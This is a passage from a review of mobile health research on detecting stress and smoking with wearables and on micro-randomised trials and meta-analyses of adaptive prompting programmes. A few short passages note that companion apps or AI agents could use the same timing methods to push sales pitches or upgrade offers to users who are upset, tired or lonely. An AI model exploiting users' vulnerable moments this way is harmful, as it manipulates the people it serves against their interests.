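*puffMarker* (Saleheen, Ali and colleagues, 2015) added wrist motion sensors to the chest band to detect smoking. The wrist sensors pick up hand-to-mouth movements, but people also make these when they eat, drink or yawn, so the software checks whether the wearer's breathing at that moment looks like a drag on a cigarette. A classifier then accepts or rejects each candidate puff, and four or more puffs close together count as smoking. On 40 hours of data from six daily smokers, puffMarker had a recall of 96.9% and a false positive rate of 1.1%.

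Saleheen and colleagues then tested puffMarker on people who had just quit smoking. Among 32 who lapsed within three days, it detected the first lapse of 28. Among 28 who stayed abstinent, it wrongly reported smoking about 14 times over 84 smoke-free days, or about once every six days. MD2K, the US research centre whose members developed puffMarker, verified lapses with a carbon monoxide monitor, which can confirm that someone has smoked but not the minute they did so. Slides from MD2K (2017) list the difficulty of validating the timing among the detector's limitations. The others are that it needs adapting for e-cigarettes and can't work with poor data or when the wearer has taken the sensors off, as a smoker about to lapse might well do.

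Although puffMarker is a good detector, most of its alarms would be false once lapses became rare. About half the participants lapsed in the three days after quitting, so real lapses outnumbered false alarms. Suppose someone further into a quit attempt lapses once a month. Over 30 days, puffMarker would have about a seven in eight chance of catching that lapse and would raise about five false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A programme that sent a consoling message about relapse after each alarm would send most of those messages to people who had not smoked.

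Because puffMarker detects a lapse only after it has started, a system must predict the lapse to help beforehand. Researchers can then test the prediction against the lapses that puffMarker detects. *Using novel mobile sensors to assess stress and smoking lapse* (Nakajima, Lemieux and colleagues, 2020) did this and found that cStress scores and heart rate both predicted lapses and were not redundant. The heart rate result matters for ordinary users because far more people own a watch that measures heart rate than a chest band. However, according to *Wearable Technologies and Stress*, the optical sensors in common wristbands measure the heart less accurately than electrodes do, and most wearables sold for measuring stress are not certified for it.

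A system can also predict the behaviour directly, without first estimating the person's state. *Smartphone movement data can reliably predict smoking lapses and cravings* (2026) used only the motion sensors in smokers' phones and predicted smoking in the next five minutes with 85% accuracy. That would make a chest band unnecessary, but accuracy can mislead when the event is uncommon. Someone who smokes 15 cigarettes a day starts one in about 8% of waking five-minute periods, so a rule that never predicted smoking would be right 92% of the time. The meaning of the 85% figure therefore depends on how much smoking the test data contained. If the model is right 85% of the time both when the person is about to smoke and when they aren't, about a third of its alarms on an ordinary day would be correct.

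### What people report, and what an agent can remember

Most health programmes avoid these difficulties by asking people about their state. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Promote Walking Behavior and Reduce Stationary Time* (Firkin, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 55% of JITAIs relied only on what users reported and 21% used sensors in real time. The usual method is ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questionnaires several times a day in ordinary life.

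A chatbot can ask too, and its users often volunteer the answer. When the woman in the first section's example types that her employer has just shouted at her, the companion app doesn't need to classify her heartbeat to recognise that she is upset. It also learns why, which a chest band can't detect and which is very useful for deciding what to say. Inferring a mood she hasn't mentioned, from shorter replies or a message at an odd hour, is harder, and we can't conclude much from the sensors' accuracy about how well a language model would do it.

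The choice of label would matter at least as much for text as it does for sensors. The easiest label to collect is a human reader's opinion of how the writer felt. But people hide distress, joke about it and exaggerate it, so a model that matches readers' opinions may only be reproducing their mistakes. The writer's own rating at the time is better evidence, but collecting enough ratings takes a lot of effort. *Large-scale wearable data reveal digital phenotypes for daily-life stress detection*, for example, asked 1,002 office workers to rate their stress 12 times a day for five days. A persistent agent gets similar evidence without asking whenever users mention how they feel, though users choose when to mention it.

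That selection can distort what an agent learns. Rebar (2026), in *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes*, analysed 15,614 surveys that 348 smokers filled in after some of their cigarettes. She had to leave out days with fewer than four surveys. On those days, the odds that a smoker had passed up a cigarette they would normally have smoked were 1.66 times as high as on the days she kept, perhaps because people who smoke less have fewer occasions to fill in a survey. So the analysis missed many of the better days. A companion app whose users write mainly when they are lonely might come to treat loneliness as their normal condition.

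Rebar's results also suggest which states are worth tracking hourly. Smokers' motivation to quit was fairly stable within a day, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80 (where 1 would mean no change). Their confidence that they could cut down varied more, and they were more likely to forgo a cigarette on days when it rose, especially if the rise accelerated. Because this association is across whole days, it doesn't show that the confidence came first. Someone may feel confident at six o'clock because she resisted a cigarette at four.

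In Rebar's data, a person's average confidence carried over from one day to the next better than its direction did. An agent that remembered last week would therefore have a fair idea of how confident a smoker usually is, but much less idea of whether today was going well. The stress data from Sarker and colleagues fit this pattern. The length of one stressful episode had a correlation of 0.42 with the length of the next, so past episodes help predict later ones but account for only about 18% of the variation. The most stressed participant had some days at twice their usual stress level and others at a third of it.

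A user's history can supply a baseline, but the agent still needs fresh evidence about the present. This also applies to slower-changing conditions such as chronic stress. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* reviews two studies in which wearables classified chronic stress with accuracies of 69% and 79%. Knowing that someone is chronically stressed doesn't show when her stress is worst.

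A health programme has to interrupt someone with prompts to learn how she reacts to them. For two weeks, the walking app that Firkin and colleagues designed sends a prompt at every eligible moment, unless the user's calendar marks her as busy, to learn when she acts on them. It then trains a separate set of decision rules for each user. Even then, it keeps a 10% chance of prompting her at moments when its rules predict she won't act, in case her habits have changed. A chatbot in daily use can learn a good deal from replies to messages it would have sent anyway. In the later Ally study, a model that kept learning from each participant also got better results over the weeks.

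### Being at risk and being reachable

Detectors of stress and receptivity are most useful together if people are often stressed and receptive at the same time. For years, researchers assumed that a programme should look for moments of high risk and high receptivity, but they didn't know how common such moments were. *Novel Use of mHealth Data to Identify States of Vulnerability and Receptivity*, a project description from d3c, a University of Michigan research centre, states that nobody had systematically studied the nature of the two states. The investigators proposed to do so using data from five studies of smokers trying to quit and a new trial that would randomise 150 smokers several times a day to no prompt, an easy exercise or a more demanding one.

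The existing evidence is mixed. Both Ally papers describe an earlier study of 30 people, in which participants who were happy or energetic were more available than those who were stressed. This suggests that people may be less receptive when they are at greater risk. But the prompts in that study were surveys that people were paid to answer, and someone too stressed to fill in a form might still welcome help. Neurotic participants in the first Ally study replied slightly faster, which doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since people who are prone to worry may still ignore their phones when they are most worried.

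The time of day suggests more overlap between stress and quick replies. Sarker and colleagues recorded the most stress between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., and iPhone users in the Ally study gave the most quick replies between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. But the two groups were very different, and stress and quick replies may rarely happen in the same ten minutes even if both peak in the daytime. iPhone users also replied more when walking, and stress in Sarker and colleagues' study was higher than usual in the 15 minutes after a walk. However, cStress has to ignore data recorded during a walk, so it can't detect stress at one of the times when people are easiest to reach.

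Judging by Ally's figures, only about one prompt in four or five would get a reply within ten minutes even if stress did not affect receptivity. If stress lowers that share, people will ignore most of the exercises from a programme that waits until they are stressed. A programme that waits for a free moment will often offer help when it isn't needed. Programmes could instead act early. Künzler and colleagues give the example of a woman with an anxiety disorder who is about to give a talk. Her app should offer calming advice before the talk and perhaps after it, but not during it. Another option is to ask for less effort, which is why the Michigan project compares easy exercises with demanding ones.

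Harmful influence faces the same obstacle when it needs the person's time and attention, as a long sales pitch does, but less of one when it needs only a tap on a button. A seller might even do better with a customer who is too tired to think the offer through, though a detector can't show whether tired people buy more.

Reaching a user when she is available is even easier if she starts the conversation. A quit-smoking app that detects stress has to interrupt its user, who may be busy. A user who is typing to a companion app about a terrible phone call is already paying attention to it while she is upset. That would make the app a good way to deliver a relaxation exercise, but also an upgrade offer.

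## Micro-randomised trials of prompts timed or chosen by state

To learn whether a stressed moment is a good time to prompt someone, researchers have to send prompts at some moments, withhold them at similar ones, and compare what people do next. Even a perfect stress detector could not replace this comparison. The main tool for making it is the micro-randomised trial (MRT), which randomises each person again at every decision point, often hundreds of times. According to *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, more than 80 published studies have discussed or used the design since its introduction in 2015.

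An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, to a programme or a comparison group, and shows whether the programme as a whole works. An MRT shows whether one part of a programme works and at which moments, so that designers can write better decision rules.

### The causal excursion effect

The quantity that an MRT measures is the causal excursion effect, the average short-term effect of one action rather than another at a decision point. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, give a definition that amounts to

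β(*t*, *s*) = E[*Y*(past, 1) − *Y*(past, 0) | *I* = 1, *S* = *s*].

Here *Y* is the proximal outcome, such as whether a smoker has a cigarette in the hour after decision point *t*. Given everything the app has already sent her, *Y*(past, 1) is the outcome if she gets a prompt at that point, and *Y*(past, 0) is the outcome if she doesn't. Only one of these happens, so nobody can observe the effect on one person at one moment. Researchers can still estimate the average, E, because the trial randomises which moments get a prompt. The condition *I* = 1 limits the average to moments when a prompt would be appropriate, which excludes times when she is driving, and *S* = *s* limits it to moments when the person is in a given state. So β is susceptibility, averaged over the participants and over everything about the moment that *S* leaves out.

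An "excursion" is a single departure from the trial's schedule of prompts. The same prompt may have a large effect in an app that sends one every other day and almost none in an app that sends four a day, where people have stopped paying attention. An estimate of β therefore applies only to prompts on a similar schedule.

Take the smoker from the first section, whose prompts worked better in calm hours than in stressed ones, and suppose that everyone in a trial is like her. The trial covers 6,000 available moments, and the app sends a prompt at half of them, chosen at random. (The numbers are again invented.)

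| State | Moments | Smoked after a prompt | Smoked without a prompt | Effect (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 2,000 | 29% | 30% | −1 point |
| Calm | 4,000 | 5% | 10% | −5 points |
| All | 6,000 | 13% | 16.7% | −3.7 points |

Without randomisation, the same prompts could look harmful. If an app sent them only in stressed hours, its users would smoke in 29% of the hours with a prompt and 10% of the hours without one, so prompts would appear to nearly triple smoking.

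Learning when prompts work takes much more data than learning whether they work. If we treat the 6,000 moments as independent, the average effect of 3.7 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so it would be clearly statistically significant. The 4-point gap between calm and stressed moments has a standard error of about 2.2, so a trial that measured exactly this gap would narrowly miss significance, even though the gap in the example is real.

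The app randomises prompts but not stress, so stress may not be what weakens the prompts. Stressed hours may also be hours at work, where a breathing exercise is awkward. Whether stress is the cause doesn't matter for deciding when to send prompts, but it would matter for predicting what would happen if an agent made its users more stressed.

To estimate β, researchers usually use weighted and centred least squares. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the person's recent history and a prompt term, which is 1 if a prompt was sent and 0 if not, minus the probability of sending one. The coefficient on that term is the estimate of β. Standard methods for repeated measurements can give the wrong answer here, because earlier prompts have already affected the recent history. With weighted and centred least squares, a poor model of someone's habits makes the estimate less precise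 but does not bias it in a large trial. This is very useful because nobody has a good model of why a person takes a certain number of steps at a given time.

The outcome a trial measures doesn't have to benefit the person. In SARA, which Qian and colleagues describe, researchers tested whether song lyrics, celebrity quotes and memes would get young people who drank heavily or used marijuana to fill in a daily survey. A company could use purchases as the outcome and learn when its offers sell best.

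### Walking suggestions and habituation

HeartSteps, Qian and colleagues' main example, tested phone notifications that suggested either a short walk or a brief movement such as stretching. The trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks, and Qian and colleagues analyse 37 of them.

The designers first planned a decision point every minute. They settled on five a day, 210 per person, around the times when step counts had varied most in earlier data on working people: the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. Participants set the exact hours. At each decision point, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, unless the person was driving, was already walking or had switched suggestions off. The app used the person's location, the weather and the time to choose what to suggest, but it had no measure of mood or stress.

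The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The team thought 15 minutes might not give people long enough to act, and that over an hour, ordinary variation in step counts would hide the effect of a two-minute activity.

On average, a suggestion raised the step count by 14%, or about 35 steps on a base of 253. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Thirty-five steps is perhaps 20 seconds of walking, but the average includes suggestions that participants did not read. The designers expected people to see only two of the three suggestions they received each day, because people often keep their phones in bags or coat pockets. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to stretch or move briefly had no detectable effect.

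The effect also declined steeply during the trial, which the average does not show. A suggestion raised the step count by 66% on the first day, but by only 16% by the middle of the trial. These figures come from a model in which the effect, on a logarithmic scale, falls in a straight line. The line drops below zero in the fifth week, which would mean that suggestions eventually made people walk less. The effect seems more likely to have fallen quickly and then levelled off near zero, though some people may have become annoyed enough to ignore good advice.

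One likely cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus the more often they encounter it. Participants may also have found the app a burden, or lost an enthusiasm that came more from joining a study than from the notifications. These explanations are hard to separate in HeartSteps because everyone had received roughly the same number of suggestions by day 20. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor, HeartSteps II, that lasts a year for each participant, which should show whether the effect recovers.

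Good timing matters more when people habituate to prompts, because each prompt may make the next less effective. Health researchers limit the number of prompts for this reason. The designers of BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, expected participants to tolerate about one and a half activity suggestions a day, and set the probabilities of sending them to match.

VALENTINE, a trial with heart patients in rehabilitation, used a lighter schedule of slightly less than one text a day for six months. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) analysed 108 of these patients. In the first month, a text raised the step count over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit wearers and by 10% among Apple Watch wearers, though the Apple Watch result was not quite statistically significant. After that, the results differed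 by device.

With 70,552 randomisations, VALENTINE had a much better chance than HeartSteps of showing which moments and messages work best. Atluri compared mornings with evenings, weekends with weekdays, texts that used the patient's name with texts that didn't, and younger patients with older ones. None of these factors made a consistent difference. For example, Apple Watch wearers under 65 responded more than older ones in the first month, but Fitbit wearers under 65 did not. Of the 64 comparisons across both devices and both periods, five reached significance, when chance alone would produce about three.

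These results suggest that an app can't learn much about timing from the hour and the day of the week alone. Both are crude substitutes for a person's state, so the results don't show that timing is useless.

### Waiting for a receptive moment

The Ally+ study tested timing more directly, because it randomised how the app chose when to send messages and kept their content the same. Ally+ was a new version of Ally, the walking chatbot from the receptivity studies. In *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2023) recruited 83 people through Facebook advertisements and followed them for three weeks. They told participants only afterwards that the study was about their replies.

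Three times a day, a server triggered the app to start a conversation, and the app picked a timing method at random. With random timing, it sent the opening message at once. With the fixed model, it checked every five minutes, for up to half an hour, and sent the message once the model classified the person as receptive. The researchers had trained this model on data from 141 iPhone users in the first Ally study. From the eighth day, the app could also pick a third method, which averaged the predictions of a general model and a small personal model that the app retrained as the participant's new replies came in.

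The personal model could also learn from late replies. If someone ignored a message at noon and answered at three, the app recorded noon as a bad moment and three o'clock as a good one. An agent with memory could similarly learn from when its user comes back.

The app sent 2,023 messages in total, with these results:

| Outcome | Random timing | Fixed model | Model that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
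| Reply within ten minutes | 27.6% | +10.1 points | +2.7 points (not significant) |
| Reply at any time | 73.8% | +7.2 points | +3.1 points (not significant) |
| More than one reply within ten minutes | 26.1% | +8.4 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Time to first reply | 99.5 minutes | −20 minutes (not significant) | −14 minutes (not significant) |

The fixed model raised the rate of quick replies from 27.6% to 37.7%, a relative increase of more than a third, even though it detects receptivity rather badly.

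The true gain is probably smaller because of how the app recorded messages. When a model found no good moment within 30 minutes, the app sent the message anyway and recorded it as randomly timed, so the model's results included only messages sent at moments it had approved. The app chose random timing and the fixed model equally often, yet it recorded 1,091 messages as randomly timed and only 691 under the fixed model. That gap implies that roughly 200 to 400 of the "random" messages were left over from the two models. If 250 were left over, 150 of them from the fixed model, and people quickly answered 20% of the 250, the fixed model's real advantage would be about five points rather than ten.

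The model that learned from each person timed only 241 messages, so its result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on quick replies runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 10.9, so the model may have had no benefit or one as large as the fixed model's. The comparison also put it at some disadvantage, because it started only in the second week and quick replies to randomly timed messages fell by about 0.7 points a day over the study, probably through habituation. The late start alone could have lowered its result by about three points.

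It showed some signs of improving. The share of its messages that drew more than one quick reply rose by 1.6 points a day (p = 0.045). Quick replies as a whole rose by 0.9 points a day, but this rise could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Two weeks of data are not enough to show that remembering a person improves timing, though an agent that talks to someone every day for a year would have far more data to learn from.

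All four outcomes concern replies, and none shows whether anyone walked more. This limits what a health programme can learn from Ally+, though the owner of a companion app might be satisfied with a quick reply.

### Choosing an exercise by forecast

An app can also send support at ordinary times and use the person's state to decide what to send. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* (Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an app called AI4U. The trial randomised 49 people aged 14 to 25, with up to seven decision points a day for 30 days. The app offered short exercises based on techniques such as mindfulness and self-compassion. At each decision point, it chose an exercise either at random or with the help of a forecast.

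The forecasts came from a separate neural network for each participant, which learned how that person's mood ratings changed over time and after each kind of exercise. Every night, the system trained a new network on all the data so far. Before choosing an exercise, it simulated about a day of future ratings for each option and averaged them over 15 items, such as stress, loneliness and energy. It favoured the exercises with the best forecasts but sometimes picked others. Of the trials here, this one comes closest to a persistent agent that uses its memory of a person to predict their reactions.

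Choosing by forecast raised momentary resilience slightly, by 0.147 points on a seven-point scale, compared with choosing at random (p = 0.044). The measure was a single item, "I can handle all the difficulties that I may encounter". The trial found no benefit for positive or negative emotions. With three independent outcomes, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will reach significance by luck. Rauschenberg and colleagues had aimed for 60 participants but could analyse only 42, partly because of a server fault.

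Even if the effect is real, it may not come from responding to people's states. One exercise may be better than the rest for almost everyone, and the networks would then beat random choice just by learning to choose it more often. Rauschenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A stronger comparison would be with an app that always sent each person the exercise that had worked best for them on average.

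AI4U optimised the content of the support but not its timing. The exercise came immediately after a questionnaire, which arrived at a semi-random time within set periods of the day. The networks could not delay or withhold the exercise. The trial therefore provides weak evidence that forecasts can help choose an exercise, but no evidence about whether a low moment is a good time to offer one.

### Prompts for people in distress

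Vinci and colleagues connected the cStress and puffMarker detectors to a live app for 38 smokers. They planned to randomise prompts at moments of high and low negative affect (unpleasant emotions such as anxiety, guilt and irritability), both while participants were smoking and while they were not.

The detection failed because the stress algorithm was too strict and the software had the wrong settings for the orientation of the wrist sensors. Over two weeks, only six completed surveys followed a detected moment of high negative affect, and five followed detected smoking. These faults are weak evidence of how accurate the detectors can be, but a programme that acts on a state in real time has to get such details right.

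Vinci and colleagues left those surveys out, so their analysis covers only moments that the app classed as calm or smoke-free, some of which it may have misclassified. They also included only the 16 participants who had worn the sensors and done the exercises regularly. In the final week, negative affect averaged 1.98 out of 5 after a prompt and 2.07 without one (B = −0.090, p = 0.01). Neither craving nor any other outcome measured in the surveys after prompts changed. They tested nine outcomes over three periods, and one significant result in 27 is about what would be expected by chance. Calm people have little negative emotion to reduce, so the prompts might have done more at the moments that the app missed.

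Unlike the effect in HeartSteps, this one appeared late. Vinci and colleagues suggest that participants needed practice before the exercises helped. If so, repeating prompts could have two opposing effects, because people pay less attention to the prompts but get better at doing what they recommend.

Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, avoided sensors and asked people how they felt. Their 25 participants had depressive symptoms and were looking for a psychotherapist. The app surveyed them six times a day and, at certain moments, encouraged them to contact a friend or relative. After each survey, chance selected one of four rules:

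- Prompt if negative emotion, stress, loneliness or rumination reaches 5 out of 7.
- Prompt if any of these exceeds a personal threshold, which the app calculates from the person's first week.
- Prompt if the person says it would help to talk to someone right now.
- Do not prompt.

The fixed cutoff triggered 221 prompts, the personal threshold 110 and the stated need for support only 46. It seems people were often distressed without wanting to talk to anyone about it, which illustrates the difference between vulnerability and receptivity.

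Participants preferred the prompts they had in effect asked for. They rated these prompts as better timed, and said they had sought support because of the app after 43% of them, compared with 23% for the fixed cutoff and 22% for the personal threshold. The personal threshold did no better than the fixed cutoff, although it used the kind of baseline that an agent's memory would provide. A week of surveys may have been too short to set the threshold well.

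These percentages compare different moments, so they don't show which rule made the most difference. Someone who has just said she would like to talk may call a friend whether or not the app suggests it, and may misjudge whether the suggestion was the reason. A fairer comparison, which uses the fourth rule, is between moments when the app sent a prompt and moments when it would have sent one under another rule but didn't. In this comparison, prompts increased support-seeking slightly, from 2.72 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.04). When Elmer and colleagues split this result by rule, none of the three differences was significant.

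The effect on distress was smaller still. Negative emotion fell by an average of 0.50 points between a prompt and the next survey, compared with 0.37 points when the app sent no prompt. People who report feeling terrible usually feel somewhat better a few hours later anyway. None of the four distress measures improved significantly more with a prompt, and the differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations. Elmer and colleagues designed the study to test feasibility, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

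The app in this trial never prompted people who met none of the criteria, so the trial can't show whether distressed moments are better or worse times to prompt than calm ones. Vinci and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their data included many calm moments but almost no distressed ones. A direct test of timing needs moments with and without a prompt in both states.

In the Sense2Stop trial, the app randomises prompts in both stressed and unstressed minutes. Stressed minutes are rarer, so each one needs a higher probability of a prompt if such a trial is to provide equal information about both states. For example, if a detector marks 70 minutes of the day as stressed and 650 as unstressed, an average of 1.5 prompts in each state requires a probability of about 2.1% in a stressed minute and 0.23% in an unstressed one. The paper by Battalio and colleagues describes the trial's design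 and does not report results.

MARS, the quit-smoking trial that excludes times when people are driving or have privacy mode on, allows a similar comparison. The app first asks whether the person feels a negative emotion and whether cigarettes are available. It then sends, at random, a prompt for an easy strategy, a prompt for a more demanding one, or nothing. An hour later, it asks whether the person has used any strategy. The researchers planned to analyse 4,752 decision points from 99 people, and had submitted the main results for publication by November 2025.

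In MARS, the wording of the easy prompts depends on the person's answers, so if these prompts work better in bad moods, the wording could be the reason rather than the timing. The demanding prompts allow a cleaner test of timing, because the app picks one of five exercises at random whatever the person's mood.

Missing answers could also bias the results. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* points out that someone under stress may be less likely both to follow a suggestion and to answer the survey afterwards. Researchers who analyse only the completed surveys would then overestimate how well prompts work under stress. HeartSteps largely avoids this problem because a wristband counts the steps, but trials that measure mood have to rely on people's answers.

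Apps can also predict risky moments from a person's past behavior. *Micro-randomized pilot trial of an app-based smoking urge reduction intervention* describes a feasibility trial in which young adults reported when and where they smoked for 14 days. The app then sent messages when a participant's phone entered one of those places at a risky time of day. This method needs only the phone's location and two weeks of stored reports, so it is much easier to build than a live stress detector.

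### Which trials test timing

Only some of these trials can show whether choosing the moment makes a difference:

| Trial | What chance decided | What it tests about timing |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | A suggestion or nothing, at times the user had set | Neither vulnerability nor receptivity |
| VALENTINE | A text or nothing, at times the user had set | Neither, though it allows comparisons by hour and day |
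| AI4U | An exercise chosen by forecast or at random | Neither, because only the content varied |
| Ally+ | Random timing or timing by a model | Receptivity |
| Vinci and colleagues | A prompt or nothing | Vulnerability by design, but the analysis covers only calmer moments |
| Elmer and colleagues | One of three triggers, or nothing | Prompts at vulnerable moments, without calm moments for comparison |
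| MARS | An easy prompt, a demanding one or nothing | Vulnerability, by comparing moments with and without negative emotion |
| Sense2Stop | A prompt or nothing, in stressed and unstressed minutes | Vulnerability |

The best evidence that timing changes behaviour therefore comes from Ally+ and concerns whether people answer a message. None of the results so far shows that a prompt affects a person more or less when they are distressed than when they are calm.

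Much of this uncertainty comes from small samples, which would be less of a problem for a company. In the invented trial of 6,000 moments, the gap between stressed and calm hours had a standard error of 2.2 points. A company whose chatbot had a million users could collect six million moments in a few days, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.07 points. It could then measure differences far smaller than any that health researchers can detect, provided it could tell which users were stressed.

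## Trials and meta-analyses of whole health programmes

Micro-randomised trials measure what people do in the minutes or hours after a prompt. Someone who takes a short walk after a notification may be no fitter a month later, so researchers also run ordinary randomised trials of whole programmes over weeks or months. Meta-analyses combine the results of many of these trials.

### A small effect on mental health

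*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) combined 23 studies with 2,563 participants. The programmes ran on phones and lasted between a week and six months. About half used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy.

The studies used different questionnaires, so the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g, a difference between groups in units of standard deviation:

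g ≈ (programme group's mean − control group's mean) / standard deviation.

At the end of the programmes, the pooled g was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). A g of about 0.2 is usually called small. At 0.15, a random person from the programme group would be doing better than a random person from the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the programme did nothing.

The effect was 0.21 for symptoms of depression and anxiety and 0.03 for well-being, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), so these results don't establish that the programmes relieve symptoms without improving well-being.

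Only eight of the 23 programmes adapted to the person's momentary state. The other 15 were ecological momentary interventions, which deliver support in daily life but may do so at fixed times. Von Lützow and colleagues compared results by control group type, programme length and outcome, but not by whether the programme adapted. So 0.15 is an estimate for phone-based support in general, and the figure for state-dependent programmes could be higher or lower.

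Von Lützow and colleagues rated only one of the 23 studies at low risk of bias, mainly because participants in the others dropped out or did not use the programme as intended.

### Improvement since baseline

Nine of the studies also followed people for one to six months after the programme, with a pooled g of 0.65. Von Lützow and colleagues conclude that the benefits probably last for up to six months. However, the 0.65 compares participants with their own condition before the programme and leaves out the control groups. People tend to join a mental health trial when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a few months later anyway.

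In the same review, participants improved by 0.35 standard deviations between baseline and the end of shorter programmes, and by 0.41 in longer ones, but their advantage over the control groups was only 0.15. These figures suggest that more than half of the improvement would have happened without the programme.

A much larger trial of walking prompts shows the same thing. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on 7,711 people in four groups: a control group, and three groups whose prompts were random, fixed or chosen by reinforcement learning. In the first month, the reinforcement learning group walked 676 more steps a day than before the trial. But the control group walked 390 more, so the programme probably added only about 286. The improvement is about 0.35 standard deviations measured from baseline and 0.15 measured against the control group.

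### Why earlier estimates were larger

Two earlier meta-analyses suggested that adaptive programmes were far more effective. *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)* (Wang and Miller, 2020) pooled 33 studies of problems ranging from blood glucose control to alcoholism. *Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness of just-in-time...* (Xu and Smit, 2023) pooled 14 studies, mostly of exercise and diet.

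| Meta-analysis | Participants compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Miller | People on a waiting list | 1.65 |
| Wang and Miller | People given another treatment | 0.89 |
| Wang and Miller | Their own baseline | 0.79 |
| Xu and Smit | Their own baseline | 0.77 |
| Von Lützow and colleagues | Their own baseline, at follow-up | 0.65 |
| Von Lützow and colleagues | Control groups, at the end of the programme | 0.15 |

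Much of the disagreement between the figures comes from their use of different comparators. The three that compare participants with their own baseline are fairly close, although the programmes had quite different aims. Xu and Smit used before-and-after changes even for the randomised trials in their review, so that they could combine these trials with studies that had no control group. They warn that this may overestimate the effect.

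Their samples were also tiny, ranging from 3 to 119 people, and more than half of the 21 effect sizes came from samples of 16 or fewer. The total of 592 participants seems to count some people two or three times, because it adds up the sample for every effect size and some studies contributed several. Small studies often exaggerate effects because disappointing ones go unpublished, but Xu and Smit's check for this suggested that the missing studies had larger effects. The lack of a comparison with a control group seems a more serious problem than publication bias.

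Wang and Miller's comparisons with control groups are harder to explain. A g of 1.65 would put the average participant ahead of about 95% of the people on the waiting list, which seems implausibly good for a phone programme. Participants also beat other treatments by more (0.89) than they improved on their own baseline (0.79), which in a single trial would mean that the people on other treatments had got worse. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different sets of studies, but the mismatch suggests that neither is a precise measure of what adaptive programmes do.

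Xu and Smit fairly criticise Wang and Miller for mixing adaptive programmes with ecological momentary interventions. But this mixing does not fully explain Wang and Miller's larger effect, because von Lützow and colleagues also mixed the two and found a much smaller one. Some of Wang and Miller's programmes also had a human helping to choose the feedback, and these did better. It is unclear whether an AI agent could match what those humans added.

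Definitions of JITAIs still vary widely. Van Genugten and colleagues counted only self-described JITAIs, whereas a 2026 review of diet programmes included one that sent its messages at fixed times.

### Walking, diet and young people

Reviews from 2026 are more cautious than the early meta-analyses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, found 37 studies with 6,939 participants, but only four randomised trials reported enough data on step counts to combine. The pooled effect was 534 extra steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. The individual results varied widely:

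| Participants | Number | What the control group had | Difference in daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking older adults, US | 39 | An educational video | +1,327 |
| Adults with high blood pressure, US | 602 | A Fitbit and a blood pressure monitor | +489 |
| Young adult cancer survivors, US | 280 | A Fitbit, a scale and a website | +371 |
| Adults of low socioeconomic status, Netherlands | 176 | An app that only counted steps | −202 (not significant) |

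Yang and colleagues suggest that programmes look more effective when compared with usual care than with simpler digital tools. The table roughly fits this, since the biggest effect came from the trial whose control group got only a video. But that trial was also the smallest, and participants differed in age and health across the trials, so we can't tell from four trials which factor mattered. Yang and colleagues call for more trials against static apps, because health services need to know whether the adaptive features are worth their extra cost.

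*Application of Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in Dietary Health Management* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with 2,948 participants. Programmes changed behaviour, such as eating more fruit or choosing food with less salt, more consistently than they changed weight or blood pressure. Most studies found no clear advantage over the control group. Li and colleagues argue that weight may take longer to change than a food choice, but a programme could also change many small choices without ever improving health.

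*Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 programmes for people aged 10 to 25, with results too varied to pool. One programme for smokers more than doubled abstinence at six weeks, and one for emergency patients cut binge drinking days by about a third at nine months. Other alcohol programmes had little or no effect, and a suicide prevention trial found no significant difference in attempts or suicidal thoughts. In a study of sitting time, an early reduction was no longer significant by the second week.

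Many of these studies were not designed to show that a programme works. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 programmes, found that 71% of the studies aimed to test whether the programme was feasible, acceptable or usable. All 14 studies of people with chronic disease in Guo, Chen and colleagues' *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* (2026) were feasibility or pilot studies.

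### The Quit Sense trial

Naughton, Hope and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, tested Quit Sense, an app that learns where a person smokes and offers help in those places once they have quit. They recruited 209 smokers in England through online advertisements. Everyone got a text message with a link to the health service's quit-smoking website, and 104 people, chosen at random, also got an invitation to install the app.

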